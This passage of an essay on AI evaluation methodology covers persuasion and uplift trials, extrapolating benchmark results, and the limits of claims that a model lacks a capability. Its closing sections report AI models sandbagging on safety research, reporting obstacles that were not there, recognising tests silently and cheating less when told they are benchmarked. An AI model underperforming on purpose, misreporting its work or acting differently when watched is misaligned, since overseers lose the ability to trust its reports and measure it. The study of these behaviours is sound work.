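In July 2026, Kwa (2026) published a much larger estimate, that coding agents had more than doubled the research output of staff at Anthropic. Kwa was writing for METR but giving a personal opinion that others there dispute. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Becker and colleagues had avoided this kind of measure because AI can make code longer without getting more done. Kwa's estimate concerns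 different people and later tools, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 trial, but without a randomised comparison it is much weaker evidence of what caused the increase.

The biology and programming trials differ in the type of work, the models and the measure of success, as well as in the participants' experience, so combining their results can't show that models help novices and hinder experts. A better test would give novices and experts the same tasks and randomly assign access to the same model within each group.

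### Differences between people in a large trial

Comparisons between groups of people are much more informative with thousands of participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These people were the targets of persuasion, so the experiments measured a model's effect on them, not its help with a task. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or human persuader, or to have a neutral chat for comparison.

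AI persuaders shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited members of the public did. They beat the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. AI was ahead on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the participants in 14 ways, by characteristics such as demographics and politics, which gave 49 overlapping groups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them. The other four aren't necessarily exceptions, since the result for a group with a typical effect can fall short of significance by chance.

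Of the 14 characteristics tested, two significantly changed the size of the lead, even after correction for multiple tests. The lead was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. It was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less). These findings are stronger than any subgroup result from the biology trial could be, but they are still averages, and some people in each group may have found a human more convincing.

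The AI's lead also depended on how it wrote. Debaters who had practised against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead over these debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues think explains most of the drop. Since they changed length and speed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Deaton and Cartwright want trials to help discover why something works as well as whether it does, and this experiment goes some way towards that.

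The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. This experiment used one model, one charity and a very small sum. All participants in the four experiments were online volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not extend to people who would avoid such conversations, or to persuaders who are friends or doctors.

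Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a follow-up to the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

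## Extending a result to untested tasks and settings

A trial or a benchmark covers only the cases in it, but people run evaluations mainly to learn about other cases. Cartwright distinguishes three causal claims that people easily confuse when they generalise:

1. It works somewhere. The cause produced the outcome in some cases, under the conditions of the study.
2. It has a stable tendency. The cause makes a roughly fixed contribution to the outcome across a range of conditions.
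3. It will work for us. The cause would produce the outcome in our cases, introduced in the way we would actually introduce it.

Tennessee's trials are evidence that smaller classes work somewhere, but California needed the further claim that they would work in California. The usual explanation of why California saw no benefit is that smaller classes had a stable tendency to help, but worse teaching and classrooms cancelled it out.

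A known tendency supports a prediction about whether a change will make results better or worse than they would have been without it, but not whether they will be better or worse than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average reading score was 60, smaller classes added 5 points, and worse teaching and rooms took off 5. The average would still be 60. The claim that smaller classes tend to raise scores would be correct, because large classes with the same teachers and rooms would have scored 55, but an official who had promised parents an improvement would have been wrong. A company could make the same mistake if it predicted better results from switching to a better-trained AI model but shortened the answers to pay for it.

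### When the size or direction of an effect carries over

A result is simplest to extend when the cause makes the same difference to everybody, in the study and outside it. Cartwright expects this to be rare, because an effect usually depends on what the cause acts on, as the pull of gravity depends on an object's mass. An effect also keeps its size if the same causal laws apply in both places and each background context makes up the same share of the cases.

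If these conditions fail, two effects can match only by accident. In the invented table of contexts A to D, arithmetic training raised success by 0.2325 on average. It added 0.30 in A and B, nothing in C, and lowered success by 0.15 in D. A school with 77.5% of its cases in A and B and the rest in C would also see an average increase of 0.2325, but a slightly different mix would produce a different average.

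Often we only need to know that a change will help, not by how much. For the direction of the effect to carry over, the causal laws must again be the same. The effect must also be unanimous, or the target must have a suitable mix of contexts. In the table, the effect of training isn't unanimous because training does harm in D, but the average effect stays positive unless D is more than twice as common as A and B together.

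These conditions create a difficulty for randomised trials. Researchers value trials because they can run them without knowing the other causes of the outcome, but without that knowledge they can't tell whether the mix of causes is the same elsewhere. Cartwright gives the example of Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Researchers discussing it warned against extending the results to families who differed from the participants in their homes or their reasons for moving. They also admitted that they didn't know which features of a neighbourhood matter, so they couldn't say which differences would be important.

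Some effects are so large that differences between the tested and untested cases hardly matter. Reiss (2018) observes in *Against external validity* that parachutes protect people whose bones differ greatly in strength, because the effect far outweighs those differences. A model that goes from solving almost none of a wide range of problems to solving almost all of them may be a similar case, but a gain of a few points is not.

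### Reweighting the tested cases

When the mix of contexts differs but the effect in each context is the same, the evaluator can calculate the average effect in the target:

target effect = Σ P*(B) × [P(E | C & B) − P(E | ¬C & B)]

P*(B) is context B's share of the target cases, and the part in square brackets is the effect measured in that context. This calculation gave the text-message service, which has many cases in D, an average effect of −0.075 instead of +0.2325.

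The formula assumes that the effect within each context stays the same. This assumption can fail if problems within a context differ in a way that nobody recorded. For example, half of the tested problems in A might be in English, where training adds 0.40, and half in Welsh, where it adds 0.20. The measured effect would be 0.30, but a Welsh-speaking school would get only 0.20.

It also assumes that the evaluator has tested every context that occurs in the target. Suppose 20% of the target cases are of an untested kind, such as problems with diagrams, and the rest have the original mix. The tested kinds contribute 0.8 × 0.2325 = +0.186 to the average effect. In the untested kind, the effect of training could range from −1, if every case goes from success to failure, to +1, if every case goes from failure to success, so these cases could subtract or add up to 0.2. The average effect therefore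 lies between −0.014 and +0.386. Once the untested kind makes up more than about 19% of the cases, the evaluator can't be sure that training helps on average.

This range doesn't come from sampling error, so testing a million more problems without diagrams wouldn't narrow it. Reynolds connects this kind of difficulty with a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, although they imply different colours for emeralds first examined from that date onward. Likewise, a perfect record on problems without diagrams fits both "solves arithmetic problems" and "solves arithmetic problems without diagrams".

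Knowing something about the new cases helps much more. If the school knows from its records that the untrained model solves half of the problems with diagrams, training can change success on them by at most 0.5 in either direction. The range then shrinks to between +0.086 and +0.286, so the school can conclude that training helps on average without testing the trained model on any problems with diagrams.

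### Selection diagrams

Reweighting is correct only for some kinds of difference between the test and the target. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed selection diagrams to identify which ones. According to Reynolds, the diagrams encode the differences between two settings. They show when researchers can infer a causal relation in the target from experiments in one setting and observations in the other.

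A small diagram for the arithmetic model could have the labels "training", "word limit" and "success". Arrows run from training and from word limit to success, because both affect whether the model solves a problem. A square marked S stands for whatever differs between the test and the target. An arrow from S to word limit means that word limits are more common in one than in the other. If this is the only arrow from S, reweighting by the word limit gives the right answer for the target.

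Adding an arrow from S to success means that the same model, with the same limit, has a different chance of success in the target, perhaps because the school's software rejects correct answers that include units. Reweighting no longer works, since the effects measured in the test may be wrong for the school. The evaluator needs scores from the target, or has to find out what the difference is and measure it.

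The test and the school can also differ in something that lies between the cause and the outcome, such as answer length. Training makes answers longer, and a long answer may run past the limit. If the school's standing instructions change only how long the answers are, the evaluator could record the lengths of both models' answers in the school without marking any of them. The evaluator could then combine these lengths with the success rate for each length in the test to calculate the effect of training in the school. Other factors may affect both length and success, such as the number of steps in a problem. The evaluator would then have to do the calculation separately for problems with few steps and problems with many.

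Leaving the arrow from S to success out of the diagram is an assumption about the school, and the evaluator needs evidence for it from outside the test. Drawing the diagram lets someone who knows the school's software see the assumption and object to it.

### Whether causes act separately

Pearl's causal models have one equation for each effect. To predict the effect of changing a cause, the modeller replaces that cause's equation with the new value and leaves the others unchanged. Modularity is the assumption that this is always possible. Cartwright accepts it for some systems, such as a charged particle near the earth, where gravity pulls in the same way whatever the charge. But she doubts that it holds in general, because causes often act as a whole and most causal laws depend on an underlying structure that an intervention may damage.

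*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, describes an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But growing two crops required farmers to harvest quickly, so landowners started renting machines instead of hiring workers. Wages suffered, and landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured their workers' loyalty. An accurate model of the village before the project could have failed to predict these effects, because the project changed how the village worked.

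According to Cartwright, Pearl replies that a model that fails in this way was the wrong model because it left something out, such as the cost of renting machines. Cartwright answers that a model covering every possible intervention would need a variable for an open-ended range of structures, and nobody has probabilities for those. She would instead build a model for the particular case, listing the causes that will be present after the change and calculating what they produce together. She admits that there are no fixed rules for doing this well.

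Pearl's reply is convincing about known difficulties. A single one of his equations can include both the fact that training helps without a word limit and the fact that it does harm on long problems with one. It would be a problem if removing the limit also caused the provider to send requests to a different model. An evaluator who knows about this can add it to the diagram, but the reply doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know, and whose causal model will give the wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

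With software, an evaluator can often change the word limit alone, the training alone and then both, and look for effects that the equations don't predict. But the people using the model may also change their behaviour once they have it, and a benchmark run beforehand can't measure that. For example, children with a homework helper may stop trying the easy problems themselves, or bring it questions they would previously have skipped.

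### The extrapolator's circle

All these methods require knowledge of the target, which the evaluator usually lacks. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result carries over, researchers must know that the target is similar in the ways that matter. But if they already knew how the cause worked in the target, they wouldn't need the study.

Steel proposes comparing the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ, or at later stages where an earlier difference would show up. Trott describes Steel's main example, aflatoxins, a group of poisons that cause cancer in rats. Researchers hadn't found the same effect in mice, and a trial on humans would be unethical, so they compared how the three species process the poisons. The early stage was similar in all three, but at the next stage mice were extremely good at making the poisons harmless, while rats and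 humans weren't. The DNA damage found in living rats also occurred in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers didn't have to trace the whole process in a living person.

An evaluator could try something similar with the homework helper. Marking thousands of real conversations may be too much work, but it's easy to check whether the model has picked out the right numbers from a child's message. If it does this as accurately as in the test, misspellings and missing punctuation probably aren't interfering with that step. The evaluator would need to check separately for differences in later steps, such as how well a child follows the explanation.

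Reiss objects that the method is demanding, because biological mechanisms are hard to learn about even in the laboratory and social mechanisms are harder. For language models, the method looks feasible for a narrow skill whose steps an evaluator can observe. It is much less promising for "reasoning", because nobody has found a convincing mechanism for it.

Sometimes people can instead change the target setting to match the test. Reiss describes how the US communications regulator arranged laboratory tests of different rules for auctioning radio spectrum, then ran the real auctions by the rules that had worked best. A school could do the same by adopting the harness from the evaluation, with no word limit and the same calculator. Some differences would remain, because the school can't make the children write like benchmark authors.

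### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks researchers are wrong to start by establishing a claim about a population they can experiment on and then ask whether it extends to the one they care about. Each step can fail. In his numerical example, studying the target directly would make a claim 70% probable, and a claim that is true of the study population has an 85% chance of being true of the target. Just to match the direct evidence, the study must then show that the claim is about 82% likely to be true of the study population, because 0.82 × 0.85 is about 0.70.

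The calculation slightly understates the support the indirect route can give, because a claim can be true of the target even if it is false of the study population, and researchers can use both kinds of evidence together. But it shows how quickly confidence falls when one uncertain inference depends on another.

Reiss would start with the claim about the target, ask what evidence to expect if it were true, and then try to rule out other explanations of that evidence. Experiments on other populations can still provide some of this evidence. All known human carcinogens that scientists have adequately tested on animals cause cancer in at least one species. So if a substance causes cancer in humans, we should expect a positive animal test, whether or not the species resembles us. Such a test justifies very little on its own, because a substance could cause cancer in mice and be harmless to people.

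Animal tests can also suggest what to look for in people. Vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, caused a very rare liver cancer in rats and mice, and doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to it. The cancer was so rare that hardly anything else could explain these cases. The human cases justified the conclusion that vinyl chloride causes this cancer in people, a hypothesis that the animal tests had made more specific.

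A benchmark of tidy textbook problems could be useful to a school in two ways. Any model that copes with children's real homework should be able to solve such problems, so failing them would be a bad sign, though passing them would be little reassurance. The school could also use a pattern of errors on the benchmark, such as trouble with irrelevant details, to decide what to look for in real conversations.

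Reiss's advice suits many uses of AI better than it suits medicine, because trying a model on a sample of real requests is often cheap and harmless. It is less useful when the target doesn't exist yet, or when testing it directly would be dangerous. For example, an evaluator can't sample real attempts to build a weapon with next year's model, and so has to rely on indirect evidence and accept the extra uncertainty.

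### Predicting success on new tasks

Evaluators can test how well results extend to new tasks by hiding some tasks, predicting the results on them and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this on a large scale in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), using a method they call ADeLe. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

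In ADeLe, a language model follows written rubrics to rate each item's demands from 0 to "5 or above" on 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five are areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An additional score records how hard the answer is to guess.

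Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. A model's ability on a dimension is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose other demands are no higher. Unlike an item response theory estimate, this estimate doesn't change when the evaluator tests additional models. If an item demands level 4 of an ability that a model has only at level 2, the method predicts failure and attributes it to the shortage of that ability.

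The main test of prediction used a separate program for each model, called an assessor, trained to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from the item's demand levels. The test compared these assessors with two kinds that work from the question's text. One uses averages of numerical codes for the words, and the other is a small language model with extra training for the task.

The measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the probability that an assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. So does the ordinary benchmark average, because it makes the same prediction for every item. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

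| Hidden during training | Demand levels | Word codes | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand levels have no advantage over the small language model on familiar tasks, but they help when the material is new, which suggests that the other two assessors relied partly on features specific to certain benchmarks. Estimated and actual success rates typically differed by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

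Predictions got noticeably worse on new benchmarks for models that write out their reasoning. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the data, including a shortage of items hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect better coverage to make predictions as good for new tasks as for familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

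Coverage matters here for the same reason as in the reweighting formula. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) builds profiles from 19,535 benchmark items. None of the items reaches level 5 on any dimension, and few reach level 4. Every item requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. Predicting a model's success at a job with harder demands therefore means extrapolating beyond the data.

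The results are good evidence that a description of an item's demands helps predict success on another benchmark. They are weaker evidence for the causal explanations that Zhou and colleagues also want to give, because the assessor learns any association between demand levels and success, including accidental ones. If items with high reasoning demands also tend to have an awkward format, the assessor can correctly predict failure from the reasoning demands even when the format is the cause. Matched items that differ in only one demand would test the causal explanations better. The hidden material also came entirely from benchmarks, so the study doesn't show how well the method would predict success in a school or an office.

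A model may also fail a task it has the ability to do, because of its propensities, or tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, tested whether adding propensities improves prediction. More of an ability is always better in their model, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

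θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and *a* sets how sharply success falls outside it. A makes the highest probability equal to 1, and σ is the same function as in BenchMIRT's formula. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless model would go for the $500 and a very cautious one would take the $10, though both might be able to do the sum.

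The first experiment used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. For half of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer. Prompts made the models either more hesitant or more willing to answer beyond their knowledge. Adding information about how each question bears on this tendency raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt.

They then tried six existing benchmarks, including a law school admission test, that were not designed with propensities in mind. Across 12 models, adding information about propensities barely changed AUROC on familiar benchmarks (+0.0015). When they held out each benchmark in turn, the same information raised AUROC by 0.019 and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models. The p-value for this gain (0.0068) assumes that the models are independent, but they came from only four families and all faced the same six benchmarks, so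 the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The gain is also small, and it supports the modest conclusion that a model's tendencies are among the conditions that can differ between a test and a new task.

### Steps that don't form a chain

Most claims about a use of AI depend on several inferences at once. A law firm might reason that a model scored well on legal questions, that products built on it will therefore write good memos, and that lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step isn't enough:

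Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference C₁ followed by C₂. Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the purpose.

Findings about separate steps of a task may not cover the whole task, even when each finding is true. In one invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. The example also includes a study in which lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from a product that searches for its own texts. But a fifth of the product's memos miss a case that decides the matter. Nobody checks for missing cases, so those memos are still seriously defective in their final form. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were looking for made-up citations.

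Something similar has happened with commercial legal research tools. Sellers had advertised the tools as free of invented material, which they inferred from the tools' use of trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters produced invented material on more than 17% of queries.

To find such gaps, Reynolds would compare each pair of studies being linked on the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A shared phrase such as "legal tasks" doesn't show that they match.

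Even steps that match on all five can give a wrong answer. In an invented example, two products each write 100 memos from the same requests. The one with the higher benchmark score makes 10 defective drafts and the other makes 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Multiplying each product's defect rate by the 10% that reviewers miss predicts that 1% of the better product's final memos and 4% of the other's will be defective. But suppose reviewers catch all 40 of the weaker product's defective drafts because the mistakes are obvious, and only 5 of the better product's 10 because the mistakes are subtle. Then 5% of the better product's final memos are defective and none of the other's are, so using the average catch rate reversed the ranking.

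The correct calculation needs the chance that a defect survives review for each benchmark score separately:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

B is the benchmark result, D is the state of the draft, and Z is the state of the final memo. The sum runs over the possible states of the draft. Replacing P(Z | D, B) with P(Z | D) is safe if the benchmark result gives no further information about the review once the state of the draft is known.

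Reynolds's longest example, also with invented results, involves an Ontario employment law group considering a research assistant product. The firm keeps every part of the product and the review procedure unchanged, and limits the trial to requests about whether a dismissal clause is enforceable and requests about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. It samples 200 later requests of each kind. Before anyone sees the product's answers, two lawyers list the cases that a good memo must cite. The firm also runs each request with similar but irrelevant cases added to the search results.

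The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective, and if no final memo contains an untraceable citation. It rejects a use if it is 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if any final memo contains such a citation.

| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause | Ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
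| Dismissal clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | Ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |
| Notice period | Irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected |

The unresolved result has only one more defect than the supported one, but that raises the upper limit from 2.35% to 3.11%. The firm could collect more cases of the unresolved kind, but it can't add the ordinary ones to make the estimate look more precise. The good result on dismissal clauses also doesn't extend to notice periods, although both fall under "employment law". A later version of the product would need new evidence.

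This trial doesn't show that the benchmark predicted anything. The firm tested only one product, and its benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. To test whether scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several products with different scores on the same requests. For its own decision, the firm can use the local trial instead of the benchmark, much as Reiss would recommend. The score might still help it choose which product to try first.

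## Claims that a model lacks a capability

Decisions about safeguards often rest on a claim that a model can't do something, as when Anthropic placed models below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace scarce weapons experts. The evidence for such a claim is mostly failed tests, and a model can fail for many reasons besides lacking the capability.

One genuine success shows that a model can do something in some context, but a claim that it can't applies to every context within the claim's scope, which may include prompts and harnesses that do not exist yet. The same follows from Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which one suitable set of background conditions is enough for a capability, so anyone who denies the capability has to rule out every set.

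Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because further training, better tools or a new way of prompting might turn a failure into a success. They also write that completing a task establishes the capability conclusively. That doesn't hold if the model found the answer in a file, but they are right that a success is much stronger evidence of a capability than a failure is of its absence.

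How hard a claim is to support depends on how much it covers, not on whether it is negative. No number of successes can show that a model never fails, though a single failure shows that it sometimes does. Negative claims can also be narrow. A school that has settled on one form, one word limit and one version of a model can show that the model rarely solves its problems about as easily as it could show that the model usually solves them.

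### No successes in a hundred cases

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 cases at random from the target population and the model fails them all. If its true average success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The probability that a model fails all of 100 independent attempts falls to 5% when its average success rate, *p*, is 2.95%, so an evaluator who sees 100 failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* failures and no successes is 3/*n*, so 1,000 failures would lower it to about 0.3%.

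The limit applies only to the average. The model could have a success rate of 100% in a subpopulation that makes up 1% of the cases, and its average would still be well below 3%. A sample of 100 misses such a subpopulation entirely about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Rarer subpopulations are much harder to find:

| Share of all cases | Chance that 100 cases include none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including one |
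|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

Repeated runs of the same item don't count as separate cases. If a model either always solves an item or never does, ten runs on each of ten items amount to only ten cases, and the upper limit on its success rate is 26% instead of 3%. The calculation also assumes random sampling, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous tasks to sample from. If a model succeeds in 1% of cases, an attacker who finds those cases can use them every time.

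### Effects that cancel

Some negative claims are that something makes no difference. A developer might say that extra training added nothing to a model's skill, or that access to the model doesn't help people with a dangerous task. Cartwright points out that equal success rates with and without a supposed cause don't establish that the cause has no effect, because its benefits in some subpopulations may cancel its harm in others.

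For example, suppose that half of the people in an uplift test have laboratory experience and half don't, and that 20% of each group would succeed without the model. The model raises the experienced people's success rate to 30%, because they recognise its good advice, and lowers the beginners' rate to 10%, because they follow its bad advice. The overall rate is 20% with or without the model. A developer who concluded that the model gives no help would be wrong about the experienced people, who are the most likely to do damage with it.

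If a model's true average success rate is exactly zero, the model fails in every context in the population, because no context can have a success rate below zero. A true average effect of zero doesn't show that the effect is zero in every context, because positive effects in some contexts can cancel out negative effects in others.

### Weak elicitation

An evaluator may also fail to elicit a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On the CyberSecEval 2 security tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than it can hold). With a different harness, Project Naptime, it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Someone who relied on the first result would have concluded that the model could rarely carry out this kind of attack.

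Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on specialised tools, though they called this very uncertain. But GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed greatly between two harnesses, which shows that harnesses still mattered a great deal in September 2026.

Text in the prompt can supply knowledge that a model lacks. A model that fails every task in an obscure programming language might complete them once a user pastes in the manual. Barnett and Thiergart therefore doubt that a model's failure at the component skills of a dangerous task shows that it cannot do the whole task.

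Failing to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on the evaluators' detection rate, meaning how likely they were to find the capability if it existed. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model has the capability. A failed search lowers that chance to about 15% if the detection rate is 30%, and to about 2% if it is 90%. A long and inventive search can therefore be strong evidence, but the evaluators need some basis for claiming a high detection rate, such as a record of how often others later elicited capabilities that the same team had judged absent.

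Evaluators are more likely to find a capability the model has if they test a version without safety training or train the model on the task itself. Training on the task requires examples. If the task is finding software flaws, people can provide examples of known flaws, but not of kinds that nobody has discovered.

### Broken items

A capable model can fail a test item because the item is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of the problem and the existing code, then writes a change that has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

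They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details and so rejected many correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed. Those are the problems that matter for a claim about what models can't do. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so if nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures may have had nothing to do with the models' limits.

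Some models passed faulty items anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training. A model without that knowledge could fail the same item despite being better at programming.

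OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task the filter had not flagged.

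The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the best-scoring model must have passed some of them, amounting to at least 7.7% of all tasks, because the two percentages add up to 107.7. A model can pass a broken task if, for example, the tests accept incomplete work, as some of these do. A broken item can therefore hide a model's weakness as well as its strength. Before treating a failure as evidence about a model, an evaluator should check that someone could solve the item from the description and that a correct solution would pass.

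### Underperformance

Sometimes the test item is sound but the model does less than it could. Evaluators call this sandbagging when the model does it deliberately. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a report in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks under different framings. The model earned about 10% of the points on a hidden marking scheme when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research.

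OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in ordinary work, where the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams, one of the investigators, said they had no evidence the underperformance was strategic. He suggested the model might find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, the 10% is too low an estimate of how much of this work the model can do.

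### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI could detect that gap because it varied the framing. But every case in a suite is still a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the change can affect both sides of every comparison within the suite. An evaluator could match the items perfectly, divide them into subpopulations and add many more without discovering the change. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the suite's results, such as records of real use or measurements of the model's internal activity.

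Models often recognise tests without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

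Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, not even whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

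A model may behave better or worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The test measured whether they respected warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

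A model's belief about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether it recognised a test. Infobae reports that the model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in its material. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the comparison with real use, where the situations matched only approximately.

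*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal test of adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the rate for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The test used a single artificial setting, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect really differs this much between neighbouring models, an evaluator can't measure it once and apply the same correction to the next model.

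These studies are about conduct, but a model that recognises a test could also hold back a skill. Tests may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also makes its tests more realistic by having a new model continue real conversations, although inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that the setting is artificial.

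### What a safety argument has to assume

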